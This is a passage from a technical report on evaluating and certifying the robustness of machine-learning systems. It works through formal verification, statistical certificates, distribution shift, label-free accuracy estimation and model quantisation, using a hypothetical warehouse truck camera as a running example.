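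But this requirement rules out only one bad answer, so a network could meet it and still advise a turn into the intruder's path. It also covers only a small part of the possible encounters and assumes that the sensors measure the intruder's position correctly. It treats each piece of advice separately, although avoiding a collision takes a series of them. Researchers study the whole series with reachability analysis, which requires a model of how both aircraft move.

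Each of the 47 counterexamples shows that a network breaks a requirement, but engineers still have to find out whether the drone would be in danger or the requirement was too strict.

Collins Aerospace contributed a problem set on networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Besides local robustness, the requirements include monotonicity, meaning the estimate must move in only one direction as certain readings rise. Several tools settled all 62 problems, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. Requirements like these are easier to connect to safety than a limit on pixel changes.

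### Three groups of methods

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series divides methods for assessing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods calculate metrics on test data, formal methods produce proofs, and empirical methods include field trials, benchmarking and human judgement of a system's outputs. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted this part, a technical report, as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023).

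Part 2 covers formal methods and Part 3 will cover statistical ones. According to ISO, voting on the draft of Part 3 has closed, but the standard is still under development. The draft (ISO, 2025) requires developers to choose and justify their own threshold before the assessment, and to test perturbations both separately and in meaningful combinations. It also states that statistical methods give no guarantee, although they can explore the whole input space and find counterexamples.

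For EASA's MLEAP project, Galibert and colleagues rated the three groups for several purposes:

| Purpose | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the trained model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Exploring corner cases | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Together with statistical methods |
| Relevance (whether the right features drive the answer) | By expert judgement | Not suitable | Together with empirical methods |
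| Reachability | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Large systems | Needs human work | By sampling | Only locally |

These are advance judgements rather than measurements, but the last row agrees with the contest results. Galibert and colleagues found that most properties tools can verify are local, except where a network has few enough inputs for a global proof. They recommend combining methods, and in 2024 they described most formal tools as academic. Since then, MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* has documented an interface to the contest's winning tool in the company's commercial software.

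For the truck camera, "local" means that each proof covers only images very close to one test image. The next image the camera takes will almost certainly not be close enough to any test image to be covered. Even if the developers proved robustness around 95% of their test images, that figure would only be an estimate for new images, like any other test score.

### Certifying a maximum failure probability

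Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose replacing proof with a statistical certificate. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability δ (delta) and a range of perturbations ε. The developer then follows these steps:

1. Draw a sample of images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make randomly perturbed copies of each image within ε, and record the highest score that the network gives to any wrong answer.
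3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and if they do not, try to transform them so that they do.
4. Use the normal curve to calculate how likely the score is to reach the level at which the network fails.
5. Average the results over all images and add a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for any distribution of bounded values.

The system passes if the result is no higher than δ. A test laboratory could run this test without access to the network's internals. The proposal also moves the choice of acceptable risk from the provider to the authority, which must make it publicly before the test. This change addresses a gap in the AI Act and does not depend on the particular statistics used.

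The statistics are the weaker part. Suppose 1,000 perturbed copies of an image give wrong-answer scores with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network fails at 0.50, six standard deviations above the mean. The normal curve then gives a failure probability of about one in a billion, but none of the 1,000 scores came near 0.50. If one perturbed image in 100,000 hits a weak spot and fails, the sample has a 99% chance of missing it. The scores would still look normally distributed, but the true failure probability would be about 10,000 times higher than calculated. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

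They also report that, on small ACAS Xu networks, the method's estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method. For a language model whose inputs contained random typing errors, the scores often failed the test for normality, but the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. That error is small for ordinary failure rates, but it is 1.7 million times larger than 10⁻⁹, the limit that Levy and Perl borrow from aviation for their example of an emergency braking system.

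If the scores are not normal, one of the proposed remedies is to narrow ε until they are and declare the rest uncertified. The normality requirement would then help determine which conditions the certificate covers, although an assessor cares about the conditions in which people use the product.

Hoeffding's inequality works without normally distributed scores but requires a lot of data. To keep the margin below 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, a developer would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. For a 3% limit and a measured rate of 2.5%, about 92,000 images would be enough, so the approach is more realistic for limits like the truck camera's than for those of flight controls.

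The procedure also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so it would not count the pedestrians whom the truck camera misses in unperturbed images. Another problem is that the aviation limit is set per hour of operation, whereas the test measures failures per perturbed image. Converting one to the other depends on how many images the camera takes (108,000 an hour at 30 a second) and how many consecutive failures it takes to cause harm. The braking example contains no measured results that could resolve either problem.

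Levy and Perl reject formal proof partly because they consider it infeasible for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. The VGG-16 results show that proof is now feasible for larger networks when the perturbations are small, though it still requires access to the network's weights.

### Rain, dirt and attackers

A common objection to all this work is that small pixel changes have little to do with what goes wrong in use. A proof for ε = 2/255 does not cover making an image 10/255 brighter, which hardly matters to a human viewer. It also does not cover dirt on the lens, which can change the pixels behind it by 100/255 or more, or a new camera, which changes almost every pixel.

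One reply is to define the permitted changes by their physical cause. If the developers multiply all pixel values by a brightness factor between 0.8 and 1.2, the tool has to cover the range of a single number instead of 10,000 pixels. Researchers call such a range a semantic perturbation set. In the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN completed proofs for 93 of 100 problems in which a camera moves or turns in a room. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, and a truck's vibration would move its camera much further.

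Rain and dirt are harder to express as a formula. For one problem set, researchers trained a second network to produce distorted versions of handwritten digits. In 64 of 72 cases, α,β-CROWN proved that a classifier gives the right answer for all permitted distortions. Developers could try the same with rain, but the proof would cover only the rain that the second network can produce. They would need to check that rain against real rain, as they would a simulator's.

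The other reply is about security. Article 15 requires protection against adversarial examples where appropriate, and random tests rarely find them. Levy and Perl's certificate explicitly excludes malicious attacks, so a provider would need separate evidence of protection against them.

Even then, ε has to match what an attacker can do. Someone who wants to fool the truck camera is more likely to wear a printed pattern than to change every pixel by two steps. Changing the pixels would require access to the connection between camera and detector, and an attacker with that access could replace the whole image. Guarantees against small changes matter more for software that accepts files from strangers, such as a service that checks uploaded identity photos.

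A worst-case search with a small ε is still a cheap way for the truck's developers to find out whether a detector is fragile, but more of the budget should go to images taken through dirty lenses. If the truck also has a small network that turns distance and speed into a braking command, that network is a much better candidate for proof than the detector, because it has only two inputs and a tool can check over their whole range that it brakes whenever a person is closer than the stopping distance.

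## When benchmark accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

The maker of the hypothetical truck camera measured a weighted miss rate of 2.5% on images from warehouses the developers had visited. A customer's warehouse will differ from these, often in ways nobody has listed. Before applying the score there, an assessor needs either a way to correct for the differences or a reason to think they do not matter.

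### Reweighting the test results

Importance weighting corrects for differences in how often each kind of case occurs. Each test case x gets the weight

w(x) = frequency of x in use / frequency of x in the test

and the estimated error rate in use is

(w(x₁) × e₁ + w(x₂) × e₂ + … + w(xₙ) × eₙ) / n

where e is 1 if the system got the case wrong and 0 if it got it right.

Lit aisles make up 90% of the invented camera's test images but only 70% of its encounters with pedestrians, so each aisle image has a weight of 70/90, or about 0.78. Dock images have a weight of 2.5 and yard images a weight of 5. With these weights, the 90 misses in the aisles count as 70, the 24 at the docks as 60 and the 24 in the yard as 120. The total is 250 in 10,000, or 2.5%. Calculating the profile-weighted miss rate is therefore importance weighting with three kinds of case.

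Developers can also weight individual test images. They train a second program to distinguish test images from unlabelled field images, using equal numbers of each. If the program estimates a probability q that a test image came from the field, the image's weight is q / (1 − q). For example, a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4.

The method fails when the field contains cases that the test lacks. Suppose 5% of a customer's encounters happen in a cold store full of freezing fog, and no test image shows anything similar. The miss rate there could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the rest of the site matches the operational profile, the overall miss rate is between 2.4% and 7.4%, and the test results cannot narrow that range. Correct weights would average 0.95 here. An average below 1 warns that the test lacks some field cases, but many programs rescale the weights to average 1, which removes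 the warning.

The formula also fails when the error rate within a condition changes. If glare from low windows at the customer's docks makes the camera miss 9% of people there instead of 3%, the true overall miss rate is 0.7% + 1.8% + 1.2% = 3.7%. The formula still gives 2.5% because it uses the docks' miss rate from the test. Dividing the docks into finer cells would help only if some of the test images showed the same glare.

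### What theory can guarantee

Mathematicians have looked for guarantees that need fewer assumptions. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, describe the classical form, in which the difference between a model's accuracies on two distributions is at most the distance between the distributions. (Accuracy here has its statistical sense, as it does in all the studies below.)

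One such distance, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences in frequency. For the invented camera's test set and operational profile, it is (0.20 + 0.12 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.20. So the guarantee is that the miss rate in use is within 20 percentage points of the 1.38% in the test. That range is too wide to help an assessor check a 3% limit. Calculating the distance also requires knowing the field conditions, which was the original difficulty.

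Generalisation bounds address an easier problem. They limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, if both come from the same distribution. In one of the simplest, a developer picks a model from K possible ones after seeing n training cases, and with probability 1 − δ the gap is at most

√((ln K + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

A model with 100 parameters of 8 bits each has K = 2^800, so with a million training images and δ = 5%, its gap is at most 1.7 percentage points. For a network with a million parameters of 32 bits each, K = 2^32,000,000 and the formula gives a bound of 333 percentage points, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 100. Researchers have found tighter bounds, but large models remain a problem for those too.

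For EASA's MLEAP project, Galibert and colleagues tried several generalisation bounds on small practice models and then on the aviation tasks. The bounds could be precise enough for moderately sized networks to give some confidence that the behaviour seen in testing would persist, but they were inconclusive for deep networks. The network's architecture also affected different bounds in different ways. Some measures that developers might take as a sign of good generalisation are known to get worse as generalisation improves. They recommend supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulation and error analysis.

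A separate test set avoids most of this problem. The developers finish the model before they use the test set, so K is 1, and 10,000 independent images give a margin of 1.4 points for a network of any size. Bounds are therefore most useful where separate test data are scarce. Neither approach applies to a warehouse that differs from those in the data.

### Accuracy on the line

Real models behave much more regularly than the distance guarantee requires. Miller and colleagues showed this by training many models on the same data and measuring each one's accuracy on an ordinary test set and a shifted one. They plotted each model with its ordinary accuracy on the horizontal axis and its shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. They rescaled both axes with the function Φ⁻¹, which turns 90% into 1.28 and 99% into 2.33, so that differences between very accurate models remain visible.

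In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | New photographs of the same kinds of object | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The replication by Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Later images, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
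| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

In a closer study of several of these shifts, the type of model hardly mattered. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the answer from the most similar training images, lay on the same line as modern networks. More training data or longer training only moved a model along the line.

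Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of the data. Two classes form two round clouds of points, and the shift moves the clouds closer together by a factor α and makes them wider by a factor γ. It also moves them in a random direction, which hardly matters if the data have many dimensions. For any linear classifier, the accuracies are then approximately related by

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

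With α / γ = 0.7, as in one of their simulations, the results are:

| Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% |
| 95% | 87.5% |
| 99% | 94.8% |

The models keep the same ranking because the shift makes the task harder for all of them in the same way, but their accuracy falls. The best model's error rate rises from 1% to 5.2%, so a product using that model would easily meet a 3% error limit in the test but exceed it in the field.

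A developer can use the line to choose between models without knowing exactly where it is, but an assessor needs its position to predict accuracy in new conditions. Finding that position requires testing several models on labelled data from those conditions. If the maker of the invented camera had tested ten earlier versions on both its own test set and labelled images from a customer's site, it could fit a line and predict the miss rate of version eleven at that site.

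The high R² values also depend on the wide range of accuracy among the models. A line can fit well across models with accuracies from 40% to 95% and still be a poor guide to which of two models at 94% and 95% will do better elsewhere. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) gives some support for this concern. The networks trained in that study ranged only from 88% to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and conventional measures on those images only weakly predicted how useful the networks' features were for another data set. But the second data set contained different kinds of object, so this was a more demanding test than a change of warehouse.

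Under some shifts, there is little or no linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data. Miller and colleagues tested models on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the new one. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the R² between accuracy on the original and noisy images was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the images, as their theory predicts. The theory helps explain exceptions after the fact, but an assessor would struggle to tell in advance which kind of shift a new site will bring.

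### Shortcuts and hidden reversals

The simple model assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the classifier learned. This is false if the classifier relies on a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well on these images and miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

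A classifier's accuracy can fall sharply when a cue it relied on in training no longer matches the right answer, as a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows. Colour matched the right answer in up to 98% of the training cases, and the shifted test reversed that rate, so a 98% match in training became a 2% match in the test. As the match rate in training rose, an ordinary classifier's training accuracy approached 99% and its accuracy on the shifted test fell to 14%. A classifier that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. Few real cues reverse so completely, but object detectors show a milder version of the effect. In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025), a stronger link between colour and vehicle type raised the detector's score for trucks by 4.2% on test images with the same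 link and lowered it by 21% on images without it.

Models with higher accuracy on the original test rarely seem to have lower average accuracy elsewhere, though one would expect this if spurious cues were common. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that averaging hides the failures these cues cause. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each data set and recorded which shifted images each model got right. A program then searched for the images on which models with higher accuracy on the original test did worse.

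| Shifted test set | Images or texts | Largest subset with a clear reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Online comments about other groups of people | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Wildlife photographs from another location | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 |

For the X-rays, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all the images but −0.60 in the subset, which contained 77% of them. According to *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, from MIT LIDS, this meant that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second.

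A program that searches thousands of images for a reversal may find one by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked their subsets on models not used in the search, including models of a different type. The reversal was weaker in models of a different type but remained. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the correlation was close to zero in the images that models most often got wrong, so the reversals are not just a result of hard images or bad labels. But the checks used the same images, so they do not establish that the pattern would hold for the next 70,000 patients. For tissue images, nobody can say what the images in the subset have in common, which makes it hard to turn the finding into a test cell.

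A reversal is easy to picture in the invented warehouse. Suppose 80% of the people at a new site wear reflective vests and 20% are visitors in dark coats:

| Camera version | Miss rate, vests | Miss rate, dark coats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 10% | 4.4% |
| B | 1% | 15% | 3.8% |

Version B is better on average and would also score higher on a test set of employees in vests, but it misses 50% more visitors than version A.

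Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a test on shifted data can reveal that a model relies on spurious cues, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets they audited still show the line. They argue that these data sets are the wrong tests for detecting such reliance, because the cues that help a model in training also help it, or at least do no harm, in the shifted data. They suggest looking instead for natural events that break old associations, such as a pandemic.

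Stanford HAI reports researchers' advice to prefer benchmarks on which higher accuracy in the original setting does not go with higher accuracy in a new one. That makes sense for research on spurious cues, but a certification test is meant to estimate accuracy in the field. If everyone at every site wore a vest, a camera that relied on vests to detect people would work, and a test set in which everyone wore one would give the right miss rate. The provider needs a representative test set to estimate field accuracy and a separate test that reverses each suspected cue, for example with staff who have taken off their vests.

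Bad training labels can also break the correlation between benchmark accuracy and accuracy elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label errors, combined with many irrelevant features, can make the correlation negative. The model uses the irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels, which may do little harm until those features change. Researchers have found many label errors in well-known image sets, so this is a realistic concern for a camera maker who starts from public data.

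### Models with web-scale training

Most of these results come from models trained on one fairly small data set. Many current models are first trained on huge collections of internet data, which makes it unclear what counts as a shift. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that recent gains on shift benchmarks come from this pretraining and not from better methods of adapting models to new conditions.

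In the study of hidden subsets, Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, without training them further. These models showed no reversals, and the correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against interpreting this as robustness, because the models had not been trained specifically on the original data. Both test sets may have been equally unfamiliar to the models, or their internet training data may have included both.

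*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a worse result on a test designed around spurious cues, with the best vision-language model reaching 37.9% accuracy. Later models may well do better, but this result is enough to reject the assumption that large-scale training removes the problem by itself. A camera maker who builds on such a model still has to test for the cues that matter in a warehouse.

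### Artificial corruptions and natural shifts

Labelled field data are expensive, so developers would like to test on artificial corruptions instead, such as those in ImageNet-C. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this idea with 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions.

Their measure, effective robustness, allows for a model's ordinary accuracy, as the relative version of the mean corruption error does. It is

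shifted accuracy − the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from ordinary accuracy

Suppose model A's accuracy falls from 80% on the original test to 75% on a shifted test, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. If the line predicts shifted accuracies of 70% for A and 80% for B, then A has an effective robustness of 5 points and B has −4 points, although B has the higher shifted accuracy.

Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to artificial corruptions was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on the ImageNet replication (0.24). For deliberate attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Several models handled corruptions far better than their standard accuracy predicted but did no better than predicted on the replication's new photographs. Training on much larger and more varied data helped most with natural shifts, but the gains were small. In the best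 case, the drop on the replication shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

There were exceptions. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as blur and brightness changes, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average over all corruptions did. Models trained to resist attacks were also more consistent between neighbouring video frames. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one set of videos, but they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that models without this training still got more of the difficult frames right.

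These models are old, and the correlations could be different for today's models. The practical lesson probably still holds, because a corruption test is direct evidence only about that corruption. The dirty-lens test of the invented camera shows how well the camera works with a dirty lens, and it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that the camera will work in an unfamiliar building.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

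Two models produced by the same training process can behave differently under a distribution shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the ordinary test but differ in other ways. The data don't determine which of these models the developer gets.

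The 50 models are ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet that differ only in the random seed, which sets their starting values. The corrupted images are at the highest severity.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 |

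The copies' accuracy varied 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. The copies differed only slightly on ObjectNet, so the amount of variation depends on the shift.

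D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies that differed only in the random start of their final training stage performed similarly on the camera types used in training but varied more on a new type. The sample from the new camera was smaller, at 287 images, but that could not easily explain the extra variation. Two copies were also calibrated nearly identically on every familiar camera type but clearly differently on the new one. In a system for skin conditions, copies varied noticeably in accuracy for one skin type, though the researchers describe that result as exploratory.

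Underspecification is a different problem from a spurious cue like the chest tube. If a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data, every copy of the model will tend to learn it, and the remedy is better data. With underspecification, a good model may be among the possible results of training, but the ordinary test cannot distinguish it from the others.

This is another reason to test every retrained model, even if its ordinary score has not changed. It would be useful to train perhaps ten copies of the invented camera's model and run the dirty-lens test on each. If their miss rates were all close to 2.5% with a clean lens but ranged from 4% to 9% with a dirty one, the assessor would know that copies with similar scores on the main test set can differ by chance in how well they handle dirt. The provider could then sell the best copy after testing it again on new images, because the best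 of ten results is partly luck.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A camera in the field produces many images, but nobody has labelled the people in them. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from such unlabelled data.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence, a method that uses a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on unlabelled data. Suppose a program decides whether an image patch shows a person, and correctly classifies 95% of the labelled test patches. The developers find the confidence level that the program exceeds on 95% of these patches, say 0.62. If it exceeds 0.62 on only 88% of the unlabelled patches from a new site, they estimate its accuracy there at 88%. In the paper's experiments, the estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of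 earlier methods.

The other method relies on agreement between models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when models' accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree often lie on nearly the same line. Developers can measure agreement without labels, so they can run several models on both sets of images, fit a line to the agreement rates, and use it to predict accuracy. If the line has a slope of 0.7 and passes through zero on the stretched axes, as in the earlier example, a model with 95% accuracy in the test should have about 87.5% at the new site.

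*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted data sets with 1,444 trained models. It scored each method on how well it ranked the models, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance, and counted a method as effective if it scored above 0.7.

| Shifted data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
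| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet replication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods do best on artificial corruptions, which researchers mostly used to develop them, and worst on the medical data and on subgroups, where a wrong estimate could do the most harm. A negative value means that the method tends to rank worse models higher. A value near 1 means that the method ranks the models in nearly the right order, but it could still overestimate every model's accuracy by ten points.

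Confident errors seem to be the main cause of failure. In a set of celebrity portraits, most blond people are women, and models often confidently classify blond men as not blond. Accuracy estimates based on confidence are then too high. When Yu and colleagues used subgroups without such a shortcut, the failures disappeared. Agreement between models has a similar weakness, because models that learn the same shortcut make the same mistakes. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that, with a spurious cue, models agreed more than their accuracy would warrant.

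Detectors have an additional problem, because a missed person produces no box and no confidence value. A maker could compare its camera with a second detector, but both may miss the same people. Suppose that, of 100 people in a dark yard, both detectors miss the same eight and each also misses two that the other finds. The log will then contain four disagreements but no record of the eight people both missed.

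These methods are still useful for deciding which images to label first. If confidence drops sharply at one customer's site, the provider should look there first. For estimating the miss rate itself, having people search a random sample of the footage is safer. If they find 500 independent pedestrians and the camera missed 12 of them, the miss rate is 2.4%, with a 95% interval from about 1.1% to 3.7%. That interval is wide, but it does not depend on how well the camera's confidence tracks its errors.

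## From the tested model to the embedded system

The developers measured the hypothetical truck camera's weighted miss rate of 2.5% by running stored images through the model on an office server. In the truck, an image passes through a chain of other parts before the brakes act, and each stage can differ from the test.

| Stage | In the model test | In the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Lens and sensor | Steady, well-exposed images | Vibration, and exposure that lags when the light changes |
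| Image processing | Full-size images | Images shrunk to save time |
| Model | 32-bit numbers on a server | 8-bit numbers on a small chip |
| Operating threshold | Chosen for the trained model's scores | Applied to scores that conversion may have shifted |
| Tracking | Each image scored separately | A decision based on several images in a row |
| Control | No time limit | A delay before the brakes act |
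| User | No driver | A driver who may rely on the camera |

### Lens, sensor and image processing

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has measured how much the camera matters in face recognition. In its biometric technology rallies, volunteers walk through a test checkpoint while commercial cameras photograph them, and matching algorithms try to identify them from the photographs. The 2022 rally tested 40 combinations of four camera systems and ten algorithms. According to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching*, all but a few algorithms matched at least 99% of the photographs they received. But only 17 of the combinations identified at least 95% of the volunteers, and the best identified 97.4%. The organisers attributed 97% of the errors to the camera. In the 2021 rally, which focused on people wearing masks, three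 quarters of the errors occurred when the camera took the photograph (Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*).

The cameras at the 2022 rally mostly failed by not detecting or photographing everyone in a group, Arun Vemury, who led the rally, told Defense Daily. A benchmark made of photographs can't count people who were never photographed. Vemury said in Nextgov's *DHS's Biometric Rally Reveals Strong Capabilities Reliant on Camera Configuration* (2023) that NIST's evaluations don't show that cameras are a problem. If a camera photographs 94% of people and an algorithm identifies 99% of those, the combined system identifies about 93% of people, and even a perfect algorithm would raise that only to 94%.

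Across all combinations, the systems identified only 88.8% of people with darker skin in groups of four. The researchers attribute this largely to exposure, since a setting that suits one skin tone can leave another too dark or too bright. Nine combinations met the benchmark for every skin tone, so a well-configured camera can avoid the problem. Newer cameras may do better overall, but a test on stored photographs would still leave out anyone the cameras fail to capture.

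The invented truck could have a similar exposure problem. If it drives from a dark yard into a bright dock and its camera needs half a second to adjust, it travels more than a metre while its images are overexposed. Developers who photographed the yard and the dock separately would have no such images in their test set.

Software then crops and resizes each image for the model. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, found that changing the resizing method altered an image classifier's statistical accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times the effect of converting the model to 8-bit numbers. The invented truck's ODD includes people as small as 50 pixels. If the product halves the resolution to save time, the smallest people shrink to 25 pixels, smaller than anyone the model had to detect in the test.

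### How conversion changes a model

The trained model is the model as it leaves training, usually with 32-bit numbers. The inference model is the converted version that runs in the product. Developers make three common changes:

- Quantisation rounds the model's numbers to a coarser scale. An 8-bit number can have only 256 values.
- Pruning deletes some of the weights, often the smallest.
- Compilation translates the model into instructions for a particular chip, and can merge or reorder calculations.

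Suppose a simple detector multiplies three input values, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, by three weights and adds the results. It reports a person if the sum is at least 0.5.

| Version | Weights | Score | Person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.634, −0.256, 0.214 | 0.503 | Yes |
| Quantised in steps of 0.01 | 0.63, −0.26, 0.21 | 0.495 | No |
| Smallest weight pruned | 0.634, −0.256, 0 | 0.417 | No |

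A person with a score of 0.8 would probably survive either change, but this one was close to the threshold.

Compilation can change a result because it can change the order of additions, and computers round after each step. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 1,000 if the chip adds from left to right, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, the result is 1,001.

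Full 8-bit conversion also rounds the intermediate results inside the network. Developers choose the rounding scale by running calibration images through the model and recording the range of values. A single unusual image can stretch that range tenfold and make every rounding step ten times as coarse. Shin converted the same part of a detector with two companies' tools. One version lost 37% of its score and the other had no measurable loss, a difference Shin attributes mainly to how each tool sets these ranges.

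### Average accuracy and individual answers

A converted model can keep its average accuracy and still give different answers from the original. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and one text classifier with four widely used tools and compared every answer with the original model's. Conversions that strictly kept 32-bit numbers changed no answers. An 8-bit version of the image classifier ResNet-50 changed 4.07% of its answers on 7,854 images, while its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. It corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones. The other hundred or so changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

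Most changes occurred on images where the original model had barely preferred one answer. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports the same pattern in compressed language models. Two 8-bit versions made with the same tool but different calibration images disagreed on 3.4% of answers, so a provider who repeats the conversion with new calibration images has a new inference model to test.

Two networks designed for mobile devices fared much worse, losing between 2.6 and 84 percentage points of accuracy in 8-bit form. An ordinary accuracy test would catch those failures. Changes that cancel out in the average are harder to notice and can still matter for safety. Suppose conversion corrects 20 of the invented camera's misses in the lit aisles and adds 20 in the yard, where more people are close to the threshold:

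| Test cell | Misses before | Misses after | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit aisles | 90 of 9,000 | 70 of 9,000 | 0.8% |
| Loading docks | 24 of 800 | 24 of 800 | 3% |
| Yard at night or in rain | 24 of 200 | 44 of 200 | 22% |

The camera still misses 138 of 10,000 people, but its weighted miss rate rises from 2.5% to 3.3%, above the 3% limit.

Rane proposes a quick check using the 200 images for which the original model's predictions were least certain. Comparing the original and converted models' answers on these images flagged all 46 conversions that had changed at least 0.5% of answers in the main test, and none of those that had changed no answers. The developers of a detector could try the same with people whose scores are close to the operating threshold. Such a set would show whether conversion has changed the detector, but the miss rate on it would be far too high to represent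 normal use.

The chip can also affect a model's outputs. Shin ran one 8-bit model, with identical scales, on several processors. Two processors that used the same routine for 8-bit arithmetic agreed on all 1,000 test images, while pairs with different routines agreed on 958 to 965. The 32-bit version gave the same answers on every pair tested. Different routines do not always lead to different results, however. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports identical 8-bit outputs on two processors that used different routines, and Shin tested only one unit of each type of hardware. An assessor still can't assume that a result from one chip will hold on another, particularly if a safety design uses two different chips to check each other.

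In Shin's most worrying case, a Qualcomm chip did not use the scales supplied with the model. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, although the model compiled and ran without an error message. Converting the model with Qualcomm's own tool raised accuracy to 73.5%.

### Converted models under changed conditions

Quantisation sometimes reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary images but much more on difficult ones. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) reduced the weights of an image classifier to 4 bits. Its accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points on ordinary images and by 5.6 points on images with severely altered contrast. ResNet-50 lost almost no accuracy on ordinary images or on images with severe impulse noise, but its file shrank only from 98 to 91 megabytes, so the quantisation tool had probably left most of the model unconverted.

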